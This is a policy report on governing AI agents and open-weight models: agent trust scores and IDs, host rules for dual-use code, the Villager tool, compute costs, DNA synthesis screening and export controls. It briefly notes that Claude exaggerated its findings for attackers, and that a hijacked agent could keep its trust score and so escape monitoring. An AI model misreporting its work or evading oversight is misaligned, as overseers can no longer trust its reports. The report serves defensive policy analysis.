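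In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 possible risks. Ten of them reach the thresholds, and these require 17 controls. In a second example, an agent that writes and runs web applications has 48 possible risks, of which 25 reach the thresholds. Part of the difference comes from the second organisation's lower threshold for likelihood.

Because the thresholds apply to impact and likelihood separately, a catastrophic but unlikely failure can be left out. A company that requires a likelihood of 4 would ignore a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. Khoo and colleagues also warn that dangers from combined abilities, such as reading files and sending email, can remain after an organisation adopts the controls. They leave testing the framework's risks and controls in practice to future work.

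Software for enforcing such rules is available for free. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source package, released in April 2026, that checks each action against an organisation's rules before the agent carries it out. According to Microsoft, 99% of these checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so speed is no reason to leave them out, but their value depends on the rules they enforce. The toolkit also gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with its behaviour, and it includes an emergency stop switch. The trust score could help detect an agent that gradually goes wrong, but an attacker who takes over a well-behaved agent would start with its good score.

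None of this protects a tool server that accepts calls from anyone. If the bakery's payment tool ran on such a server with the bakery's bank credential, a stranger could call the tool directly and bypass the scaffold's rules. The Model Context Protocol now has an authorisation standard, but Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse, so each operation still needs detailed limits. Kim and colleagues cite cases in which servers exposed users' chats and credentials, though these cases don't establish how many servers lack authorisation.

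### Where a service can demand a credential

All these controls work only if someone wants to restrict the agent. The GTG-1002 attackers chose their agent's tools themselves. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave out Microsoft's toolkit, give the agent every permission on the machine and never register the agent.

Such a user has to follow the rules only when the agent needs something from someone else. A bank can refuse any payment that lacks a valid credential, whatever software requests it, so payment providers are a useful chokepoint. A software registry can likewise refuse uploads from unknown accounts. But a credential doesn't prove good intentions. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen Claude keys, and thieves could steal agents' IDs too. Chan and colleagues warn that investigators might then accuse the ID's innocent owner.

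Requiring IDs from agents is harder for a public website, which can't easily tell which visitors are agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that a service that deals only with agents could require IDs, but that this is difficult for one that also serves ordinary programs, which have none. They suggest asking for an ID only from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, but add that software is increasingly able to pass these tests. Once the tests no longer work, a website that wants to identify every agent would have to identify every human visitor as well.

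That would be a serious loss for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a patient who looks up an illness. It would also affect people who run their own agents. The chemist might use an open-weight model to keep unpublished measurements private, and then find that a publisher's database admits only agents with IDs from large companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would automatically issue free IDs to self-run agents, modelled on the way Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. This would keep the database open to the chemist, but attackers could get IDs just as easily.

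Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, and suggest that financial services limit how quickly such agents can send requests. A limit of 100 requests an hour for each internet address would still let the chemist's agent collect forty papers. But an attacker with 1,000 addresses could send 100,000 requests an hour, so such a limit works much better against small-scale abuse than against a large attack.

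The case for requiring agents to show ID is strongest for large payments. A mistake can be expensive, and the bank already knows its customer, so the customer gives up little extra privacy. The case is weak for reading public pages, because many people would lose their anonymity and a determined attacker could borrow or steal an ID. Phone calls and messages to strangers fall in between. A phone company could require proof that an agent has a registered owner without learning the owner's name, as long as a court could order the issuer of the ID to reveal that name.

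## Code hosts, model hubs and tool registries

Someone who runs an agent on a private computer can ignore other people's permission systems, but still has to get the agent's components from somewhere. Most free components come from a handful of websites, including GitHub for code and Hugging Face for models. PyPI is a registry of ready-to-install Python packages, and npm, which GitHub owns, is the equivalent for JavaScript. MCP registries such as Smithery help people find tools for their agents. These sites can restrict access to a component and are good places to watch for new components.

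### What a host can do

The mildest measure a host can take is to label a component. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent or sexual content, and a button that lets users report a model. A host can also leave a component out of its search results, so people need a direct link to find it.

A stronger measure is to require a login before download. Malicious programs often fetch more code from a public website once they are on a victim's computer. A login requirement can block that download and interrupt the attack, even though anyone can open an account. Researchers with accounts can still read the code.

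On Hugging Face, a model's publisher can also gate the download, so that people have to share their contact details and, if the publisher wants, wait for approval. An agent that installs its own components can't download a gated model unless its user has supplied an account token. But a publisher who approves thousands of strangers can't vet them closely, and any of them can upload the model elsewhere without a gate.

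A host can suspend a component while it investigates. PyPI designed its quarantine so that nobody can install a suspended project until an administrator restores it (PyPI, 2024). The administrator can also delete the project. An older function, "yank", was weaker because programs could still install a yanked release.

People who already have a copy are harder to reach. The publisher of a gated model has their contact details, but a registry that allows anonymous downloads has no contact details for anonymous users. An npm publisher can attach a warning to a package, but people see it only if they install the package again.

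### GitHub's dispute over exploit code

In early March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for four flaws in its email server software, Exchange, that a Chinese hacking group was already exploiting. Attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. On 10 March, an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, published code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours. A GitHub spokesperson told Vice that attackers were exploiting the flaws and that the company had to balance the code's research value against the safety of others.

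Many security researchers objected. Such code can help defenders test their own servers, and Jang said he wanted to warn people to install the fix before it was too late. CyberScoop reported concern that the code would help criminals who hadn't yet managed to exploit the flaws. Jang accepted the removal and said the code wouldn't work without changes, though three researchers found that it worked after some adjustments. The code remained available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021).

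GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), published in April, proposed distinguishing actively harmful content from code "at rest" that supports research. The final policy followed in June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains that GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security tools and assumes that their publishers mean well. The policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware from it. Publishers can appeal.

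Under the policy's later text, GitHub may restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that uses the site to deliver code. It usually does this by requiring a login, and removes the project only as a last resort. The restriction is temporary where possible, and GitHub doesn't aim to remove every copy.

This policy would probably have made it harder to justify removing Jang's code. GitHub's stated reason in 2021 was that attackers were exploiting Exchange, which is different from using GitHub to deliver the attack. But Jang had posted the code as a gist, a short page for sharing snippets. GitHub can't put a gist behind a login, so if it had decided to act, it would still have had to disable the page.

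GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) cites the company's malware policy as its model for handling deepfake tools and argues that researchers learn to detect harmful software by studying its source code. The approach relies partly on the effort needed to turn published code into a working attack. Agents reduce that effort, since systems such as ToolRosella can find a repository and convert it into a tool within minutes.

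### The rules at other sites

Package registries have reason to be stricter than GitHub. Programmers often install a package without looking at it, because another package needs it, and the installed code may run automatically. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says npm may then publish the package, block it or hold it for a person to review.

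Legitimate security tools can look like malware to a scanner. npm (2026) permits these tools if the publisher declares them as dual-use and includes a file explaining what they do and what they are for. The publisher must also use two-factor authentication, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to release a malicious version. Later versions must keep the declaration unless npm's staff agree to remove it. A criminal can write a false explanation, but the declaration doesn't guarantee publication, and npm bans malware even if it is declared as dual-use.

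PyPI adapted its policy from GitHub's but made it stricter. The policy bans direct support for attacks and adds that "this includes dual-use content", even for research. This could mean that PyPI bans all dual-use security tools, or only that a tool's legitimate uses are no excuse when someone uses PyPI in an attack. PyPI carries many ordinary security tools, which suggests that its staff follow the narrower reading. The policy also describes enforcement actions as permanent, so the unclear wording is riskier for publishers on PyPI than on GitHub or npm.

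Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. These rules clearly cover a model built to write viruses. It is less clear how they apply to a general coding model, which can write a virus but wasn't designed to.

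| Site | Written rule on dual-use material | What the site can do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Permits it, but bans direct support for attacks | Require a login; remove it as a last resort |
| npm | Permits it if the publisher declares it | Hold it for review or block it |
| PyPI | Includes it in the ban on supporting attacks, with unclear scope | Quarantine or delete it; close the account |
| Hugging Face | Bans content designed for unauthorised access or meant to generate malicious code | Disable or remove it; suspend or close the account |

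An MCP server can fall under several of these rules at once. Stein describes npm and PyPI as the default places to distribute servers that run on the user's machine, and many of these servers also have a GitHub page. If an MCP registry delists such a server, fewer people will find it, but anyone who knows its name can still install the package. To stop new installations, the package registry has to act too.

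### Villager

In late July 2025, a user named stupidfish001 uploaded Villager to PyPI. Villager is a penetration testing framework that connects ordinary security tools to AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Hacker News (2025) identifies the uploader as a former member of a Chinese competitive hacking team. Cyberspike, the China-based group behind Villager, presents it as a product for legitimate testers.

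Regalado and Rousseau (2025), researchers at the security company Straiker, reported in *Cyberspike Villager* that Villager, an AI penetration-testing tool, had been downloaded about 10,000 times in two months. They feared that criminals would adopt it, as many had adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised testing. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* reported that attackers were most likely among the people downloading it. That is plausible, but the download count doesn't show who used Villager or whether anyone attacked a real target with it.

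Villager's download count doesn't show how many people have it either. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) found that many of the 116 downloads of one malicious package came from mirrors, which are servers that automatically copy the registry. Mirrors probably account for a smaller share of Villager's downloads, but they copy each new version. If 50 mirrors had each copied 20 versions, they would have added 1,000 downloads without adding any users.

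Villager was still on PyPI when Straiker published its report, and it is unclear whether PyPI ever acted against it. PyPI's rule could support either removing Villager or keeping it. GitHub's policy would allow the framework unless attackers used GitHub itself to deliver it, and npm would now require its publisher to declare it.

### Why removal slows spread without ending it

By the time a host removes a component, other people may have forked it (copied it to their own accounts), mirrored it on another site or saved it to disk. Copies of Microsoft's speech model and Anthropic's leaked scaffold survived this way. At least one outside archive keeps packages that PyPI has deleted, probably including malware.

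Even if the original host removes a model, an archive can lead people to another copy. 404 Media described an archive of models from Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. The archive linked to copies that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, and the reporter used it to find models that imitate real people.

The effect of a removal therefore depends on when it happens and how easily people can find a copy afterwards. The table shows a hypothetical tool that people download 150 times a day, roughly Villager's rate. Without a removal, it would reach 9,000 downloads in 60 days. In the removal scenarios, copies elsewhere get either 10% or 50% of the previous daily downloads.

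| Host removes the tool after | Downloads in 60 days if copies are hard to find (10%) | Downloads in 60 days if copies are easy to find (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 1,850 | About 5,000 |
| 30 days | 4,950 | 6,750 |

Removing a component within a week while easy-to-find copies remain is no more effective than removing it after a month when copies are hard to find. Hosts could therefore gain a lot by telling each other about removals. Scanning packages before publication, as npm does, prevents anyone from copying a blocked package from the registry.

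These figures probably overstate how much harm a removal prevents. Curious or casual users are the most likely to give up when a download disappears, while a criminal who needs the tool will keep looking. Removal is more effective when an attack depends on one particular copy, because malware that fetches code from a fixed address can't switch to another copy unless its author planned for that.

A host also has no direct power over other companies' servers. In March 2024, PyPI asked a domain registrar to act against a web address that imitated one of PyPI's own. The registrar notified the address's owner, and the address stopped working ten days after PyPI's first email.

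### Who can enforce a licence

A publisher can also forbid harmful uses in a component's licence. Hugging Face promotes Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let people share a model but prohibit listed uses. BLOOM, an open-weight language model, was released under one of these licences.

To enforce a licence, the publisher has to discover the violation, identify the violator and persuade a court or a host to act. This can work against a company selling a product built on the model, because it has a known address and money to lose. A criminal who runs the model at home is hard to identify and is already risking prison for a more serious offence. An army, such as the one that allegedly used Meta's models, may be easy to identify but beyond the reach of any court that would hear the case.

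A publisher can act against a website that hosts copies without knowing who uploaded them. Anthropic got GitHub to disable copies of its scaffold this way, but Microsoft had a weaker claim against copies of its speech model because its licence was permissive. Publishers of model weights face another difficulty because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

Strict licences can also put off people with good intentions, who are more likely than criminals to read and follow them. For example, a company that tests hospital networks with the hospitals' consent might avoid a model whose licence forbids "attacks".

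### Watching for new tools

Straiker could study Villager because anyone could download it. If hosts delete such tools as soon as they appear, some publishers will move to private forums, where fewer people will find the tools but researchers will have more trouble tracking them. npm's rule avoids part of this problem because the declaration is in the published package, where anyone can look for it. Stein suggests that wide adoption of tools with a narrow criminal use, such as password crackers, could give early warning of what criminals can do.

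The UK has tried a similar approach with payments. Stein's count of agent tools was part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The trial tested whether financial authorities could tell from public tools that agents were starting to move money. Regulators were particularly concerned about cryptocurrencies, where they have less oversight and payments are harder to reverse.

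A language model rated each MCP server's power over payments from 0 to 4, based on the server's description. A server that only displays invoices scores 1, and one that creates a payment link scores 2. A server that pays through a company such as Stripe scores 3, and one that can transfer money directly, for example on a blockchain, scores 4. Human reviewers agreed with the model's ratings 83% of the time.

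The number of servers that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, which suggests that payment servers mostly grew in line with agent tools overall. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

Public repositories can reveal a development months before it reaches ordinary customers. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. A wallet tool for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. A regulator who noticed the first version would have had about three months to ask Coinbase about its plans. These examples include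 only early tools that were followed by official ones, so they don't show how often that happens.

The trial couldn't show how much money agents moved or whose it was. It also missed tools that banks build for their own use, which may matter more to a financial regulator than a hobbyist's wallet does. Data on users' locations came only from PyPI, so the authorities could at best partly tell how much of the activity was British.

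General-purpose tools left a larger gap, because an agent that can operate a web browser can pay on a shop's website with a saved card, although nobody would classify the browser as a payment tool. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study. Stein recommends scanning public tools first, then turning to interviews with companies and usage data from AI providers. Interviews can cover private tools, but their results may arrive months or a year later. Bank records would show the payments, but a payment that an agent makes with its owner's saved card may look just like one the owner made.

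## Computing power, synthetic DNA and other inputs that free software cannot replace

A host can't recall a tool that people have already copied, but most projects also need inputs that nobody can copy. Making a virus requires laboratory materials, and running a large model in private requires powerful computers. A control on one of these inputs can stop a project even if all its software is free. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, applies this reasoning to trade rules, which can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning steps or inputs that a user cannot easily avoid.

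### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises. A harmful project needs several inputs, the software among them is free, and at least one of the other inputs is scarce, traceable and hard to replace.

Suppose a project needs four inputs and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one. It then gets all four 66% of the time. A control that cuts the chance of getting one input to 10% lowers this to 7%. But if the project can find a substitute half the time, it still gets everything 40% of the time. The control's value therefore depends heavily on whether a substitute exists.

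The need for several inputs is clearer for some projects than others. A biological weapon requires materials, a laboratory and skilled people, but the French advertising agency that filled about 70 false news sites with content needed little more than Claude and the sites themselves.

Most of the software, including scaffolds, libraries and security tools, is free for anyone to download. But the strongest models are still available only as hosted services, and access to one was a scarce input for the GTG-1002 spies.

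The last premise is the weakest, because few inputs are scarce, traceable and hard to replace at the same time. Computing power is expensive, but many companies rent it out. An online account is traceable, but a banned user can often open a new one.

### The cost of running a leading open-weight model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and the processors must hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. RUSI estimates that a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or equivalent hardware. These would cost £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about seven to eight months, not counting electricity and staff.

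Running twenty agents costs less than twenty times as much as running one, because the server loads the weights once and can then answer several agents' requests together, and an agent often waits for a tool to finish. But each agent's record of its work also takes up memory, so the server eventually slows down or runs out of space. The table is based on the assumption that one server can support 20 agents at once, but the real number could be much lower or higher, depending on the task.

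| Agents at once | Servers | Rent per hour | Rent per week | Cost to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 1 | £42–47 | About £7,100–7,800 | £220,000–260,000 |
| 100 | 5 | £210–230 | About £36,000–39,000 | £1.1–1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | £2,100–2,300 | About £360,000–390,000 | £11–13 million |

A well-funded criminal group could afford one server and a government could afford fifty, but the cost is a more serious obstacle for a lone attacker who wants to run many agents for months.

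But most users don't need their own server. They can send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs an open-weight model for many customers and charges them for use. One of AISI's long attack simulations with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar. An attacker needs the expensive hardware mainly to hide requests from a provider or to run a modified model that no provider offers.

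Companies that host open models may not screen the requests they receive. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI, and found that none described a mandatory filter on every request and answer. Where filters were available, customers could generally choose whether and how to use them. The companies may still investigate abuse in other ways. But because several providers offer the same model, an attacker can look for the one with the weakest safeguards.

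### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud company can check a customer's identity and source of payment before it rents out a server. It can also notice an unusually large order, ask what the computers are for and end the rental. But it usually can't tell from an order for eight processors whether a customer wants to design batteries or attack hospitals, because customers with either aim may download the same model.

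In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

The proposed report concerned training, so it would have missed someone who only ran a finished model. The identity check would have been more useful against them, because it applied to foreign customers whatever they did with the computers. But it can be difficult for a company to find out which customers are foreign. In June 2026, when the US government required a licence to give foreigners access to two Claude models, Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. Khawam reports that the company switched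 both models off for everyone.

Customer checks also can't stop attackers who steal computing power, as UNC6508 and the attacker behind the six-hour credential theft did. The cloud company has correctly identified its customer but still has to notice that someone else is using the account.

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware avoids cloud providers' checks. The seller might keep a record of the first buyer, but it doesn't see what the machine runs, and the buyer can resell the machine. Smaller models need less hardware, and an attacker may accept a weaker model to keep their activity private.

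### How British investigators might reach hosts and private users

RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models, and have relationships, guidance and technical capabilities in place, before the models' use in serious crime becomes routine. It points out that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own needs little from companies, so investigators have fewer companies to ask for help.

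The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the authorities intercept messages and carry out "equipment interference", which means getting into a computer or other device, among other powers. The UK government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) explains when equipment interference requires a warrant. The Act can also oblige some companies to help carry out a warrant. According to The Register (2017), only telecommunications operators have an enforceable duty to help, and only as far as is reasonably practicable, but the Act defines these operators broadly enough to include many organisations.

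It is unclear whether that definition covers companies that run open-weight models for customers, or cloud companies that only rent out processors. If it does, a warrant could require them to help investigate a particular suspect, though the cloud companies may have only customer details to hand over. Someone running a server at home is much less likely to count as an operator, so investigators would probably need a warrant to access the computer itself.

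These powers are most useful once investigators have a suspect. They don't help detect a careful attacker who has never used a monitored service. A British warrant may also have little effect on a company abroad. Guidance on what the law requires could still help providers respond faster in an urgent case.

### How suppliers screen synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as text. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, medical tests and industrial microbes. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out that it can also help someone make a pathogen without first getting a live sample. This makes DNA ordering a promising place for a control.

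A supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and a match is called a sequence of concern. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, also check whether the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for the order.

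If a vaccine laboratory orders part of a flu virus, screening software flags the sequence, and an employee of the supplier asks about the institution, the project and any permits. The supplier makes the DNA if the answers are convincing. Otherwise, it should refuse the order and may report it to the authorities.

DNA screening software needs constant updates. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that these programs could miss some AI-redesigned protein sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers tested the designs only on computers and didn't show that they were dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

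For years, screening of DNA orders depended on voluntary commitments. In 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't properly vetted the order, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts. The main voluntary group is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen sequences and customers. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence screening* states that the company is a member. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt the international standard, ISO 20688-2.

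Cost is one reason some suppliers don't screen. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate that checking a customer's legitimacy costs £0.95 per order for orders above 200 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters). That is little for one gene but adds up over many cheap orders. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any estimate of the benefits depends on how likely a deliberate outbreak is, which is very uncertain. The costs are easier to measure, and Franz and colleagues say free screening software has reduced them.

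### DNA rules in late 2026

In the United States, the rules depend on who pays for the research. A White House framework released in April 2024 required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A new national policy replaced it on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

To be eligible to sell to federally funded scientists, suppliers of synthetic DNA must now screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They can no longer simply declare that they follow the rules. They must also check who their customers are, report any order the software flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will run test attacks on the software and the suppliers. A researcher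 who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA in-house. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except under limited conditions for offline use. This requirement matters because a laboratory with its own machine has no outside supplier to check each order.

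Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. The threat of losing research grants gives universities a strong incentive to comply, but it doesn't deter terrorists who don't rely on grants. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that Congress should extend the checks to the whole market, and two bipartisan bills would provide a basis for doing so.

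*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives biosecurity experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but worries about the minimum sequence length and about suppliers that each see only part of what a customer buys. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. She also pointed out that even perfect screening would miss scientists who modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

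The UK government describes its October 2024 guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders as voluntary. The guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and request updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Customers should declare any sequences of concern in advance, and for some organisms they must prove that they may legally have the material. In August 2026, ministers were considering a law that would require customer checks and reports of suspicious orders, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

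The European Commission proposed biosecurity duties for DNA suppliers in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the draft doesn't bind suppliers. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and mandatory rules. Private buyers could avoid the funding conditions, as they can under the US policy.

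Elsewhere, the main legal pressure on suppliers often comes from export law. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that suppliers in over 50 countries must screen to comply with it. But regulators can penalise a supplier under these laws only after finding that it sent dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, and the laws don't cover domestic sales.

### Why screening 90% of the market may not stop 90% of buyers

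Suppose ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market, and nine of them detect and refuse every dangerous order. If buyers chose suppliers at random and tried only once, screening would stop 90% of dangerous orders. A determined buyer can look for the tenth supplier, or keep placing orders until one goes through. The table shows how many of 100 determined buyers would succeed.

| What buyers know | What happens after a refusal | Buyers who succeed, out of 100 |
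|---|---|---|
| Which supplier doesn't screen | They never get one | 100 |
| Nothing | They give up | 10 |
| Nothing | They try another supplier until one accepts | 100 |
| Nothing | The authorities stop half of them, and the rest try another supplier | 20 |

In the last case, a buyer has a 10% chance of choosing the unscreened supplier first, so a refusal is likely, and each refusal gives the authorities a chance to intervene. Screening stops 80% of buyers even though they are willing to try all ten suppliers. The reports matter as much as the refusals, because a buyer who is refused but not reported can try another supplier.

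In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. They also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily identify those that don't.

That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with certification. American scientists need to know which suppliers they may use, but a malicious buyer could use the same information to identify suppliers without a certificate. Some of those suppliers may screen orders anyway, so the buyer would still have to guess. Only a rule covering every supplier, including those abroad, would remove the need for secrecy.

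### Payments, telephone numbers and online accounts

A fraudster has to receive money from the victim, so a bank can stop the fraud even after every earlier step has worked. RUSI describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted the network. Such a group could replace ChatGPT with an open-weight model, but it would still need a way to collect the money. A bank that delays a large first payment to a stranger gives the victim time to reconsider, though this works less well for cryptocurrency.

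Payment checks are much less effective against espionage, because a spy who copies files doesn't need the victim to pay. These checks may still identify a spy who rents a server or buys access to a model. The activist who attacked European political parties avoided them by using stolen API keys.

Controls on telephone numbers are most useful against operations that contact many people or need many accounts. A phone company can block a number that makes scam calls, and a website can ask each new user to confirm a different number. At an illustrative price of £1 per number, the website's requirement would cost an operation that needs 5,000 accounts £5,000, but a spy who needs one account only £1. Such checks therefore deter mass abuse more than targeted attacks. They also burden people who have no number or don't want to reveal one.

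Closing accounts can interrupt misuse of a particular service, but sometimes only for a few days, as with the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. A ban is more effective when the provider also recognises a banned user's new account by its payment card, organisation or pattern of use.

### The last barrier in biology and in cyberattacks

In biology, someone still has to do physical work after the software has finished. The trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 language models in the laboratory. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect (listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*). The novices' practical inexperience was therefore not the only obstacle, and a more accurate model might remove part of the barrier.

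Automation could weaken it further. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a harmless protein is very different from making a dangerous virus. But if customers can order experiments from such laboratories online, the operators will need to check the customers and the work much as DNA suppliers do.

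A cyberattack has no comparable physical step. An attacker can send a program to its target in seconds, without buying anything from a supplier that might ask questions. The last barrier is the target's defences, such as login checks, updated software, separate networks and staff who notice intruders. The criminals with the unknown flaw in a management tool also needed valid login details, so protecting passwords could have stopped them even before defenders knew about the flaw.

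How easily an attacker can avoid this barrier depends on what they want. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't get them from another ministry. A ransomware group may accept any victim that can pay, so if one hospital improves its security, the group can attack another. Fixing software that many hospitals share partly avoids this problem.

Fixing software flaws also protects against attacks that use them, whichever model the attacker has. A flaw is an input to the attack, and once everyone has fixed it, neither Claude nor a private copy of Kimi K3 can exploit it. But open-source maintainers can't always keep up. Kimmich (2026) writes in *Security, Identity and Harnessing Agentic* that the most advanced models find flaws faster than any group of maintainers can assess the reports.

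Suppose a project's volunteers can assess 20 reports a week but receive 50. After ten weeks, they have a backlog of 300. Doubling their capacity would cut it to 100. If only five reports a week concern serious flaws and the volunteers can recognise them quickly, they could handle all five without extra capacity. Good sorting may therefore help more than additional staff, but it depends on accurate reports. A model that exaggerates its findings, as Claude did for GTG-1002, would make sorting harder.

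The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, launched a programme called Akrites in June 2026 to share this work. According to Kimmich, it offers a joint response to incidents, a single process for disclosing flaws and a promise to maintain important software when nobody else will. That promise matters most for abandoned libraries, where there might otherwise be nobody to read a report of a flaw. Kimmich also notes that software vendors fund the programme and that keeping flaws confidential at first, as it does, conflicts with the open-source custom of working in public. Confidentiality gives programmers time to prepare a fix, but a hospital that doesn't know about a flaw can't take the vulnerable machine offline in the meantime.

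## Export controls, licensing and testing laws

Governments can also regulate models directly, by requiring a company to get a licence before supplying a model to foreigners or to have it tested before release. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to AI models for the first time. Those models were hosted, and export law had mostly not covered published weights.

### Why published weights escape US export law

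The main US rules on dual-use exports are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them and decides which items need a licence. The regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, giving a controlled design to a chemist who is an Indian citizen working in Boston on a temporary visa would legally count as exporting it to India.

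Export controls generally exempt material that is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to the First Amendment, which protects free access to information. Once a developer posts weights for anyone to download, people can usually send them to another country without a licence. A licence requirement would be hard to enforce, since one American could download the weights and post them on a foreign site. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, controls on open models would probably be easy to evade and could disrupt innovation.

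The Commerce Department can narrow the exemption by changing its own rules. In 2020 it did this for files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, so they remain controlled even after someone posts them online. It could try the same with model weights, though it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

The Biden administration kept the exemption when it first put model weights on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only the weights of advanced closed models. Exporting them anywhere required a licence, which officials would normally refuse outside a short list of allies. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained in data centres built around US chips, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally rescind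 it until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Encryption and intrusion software

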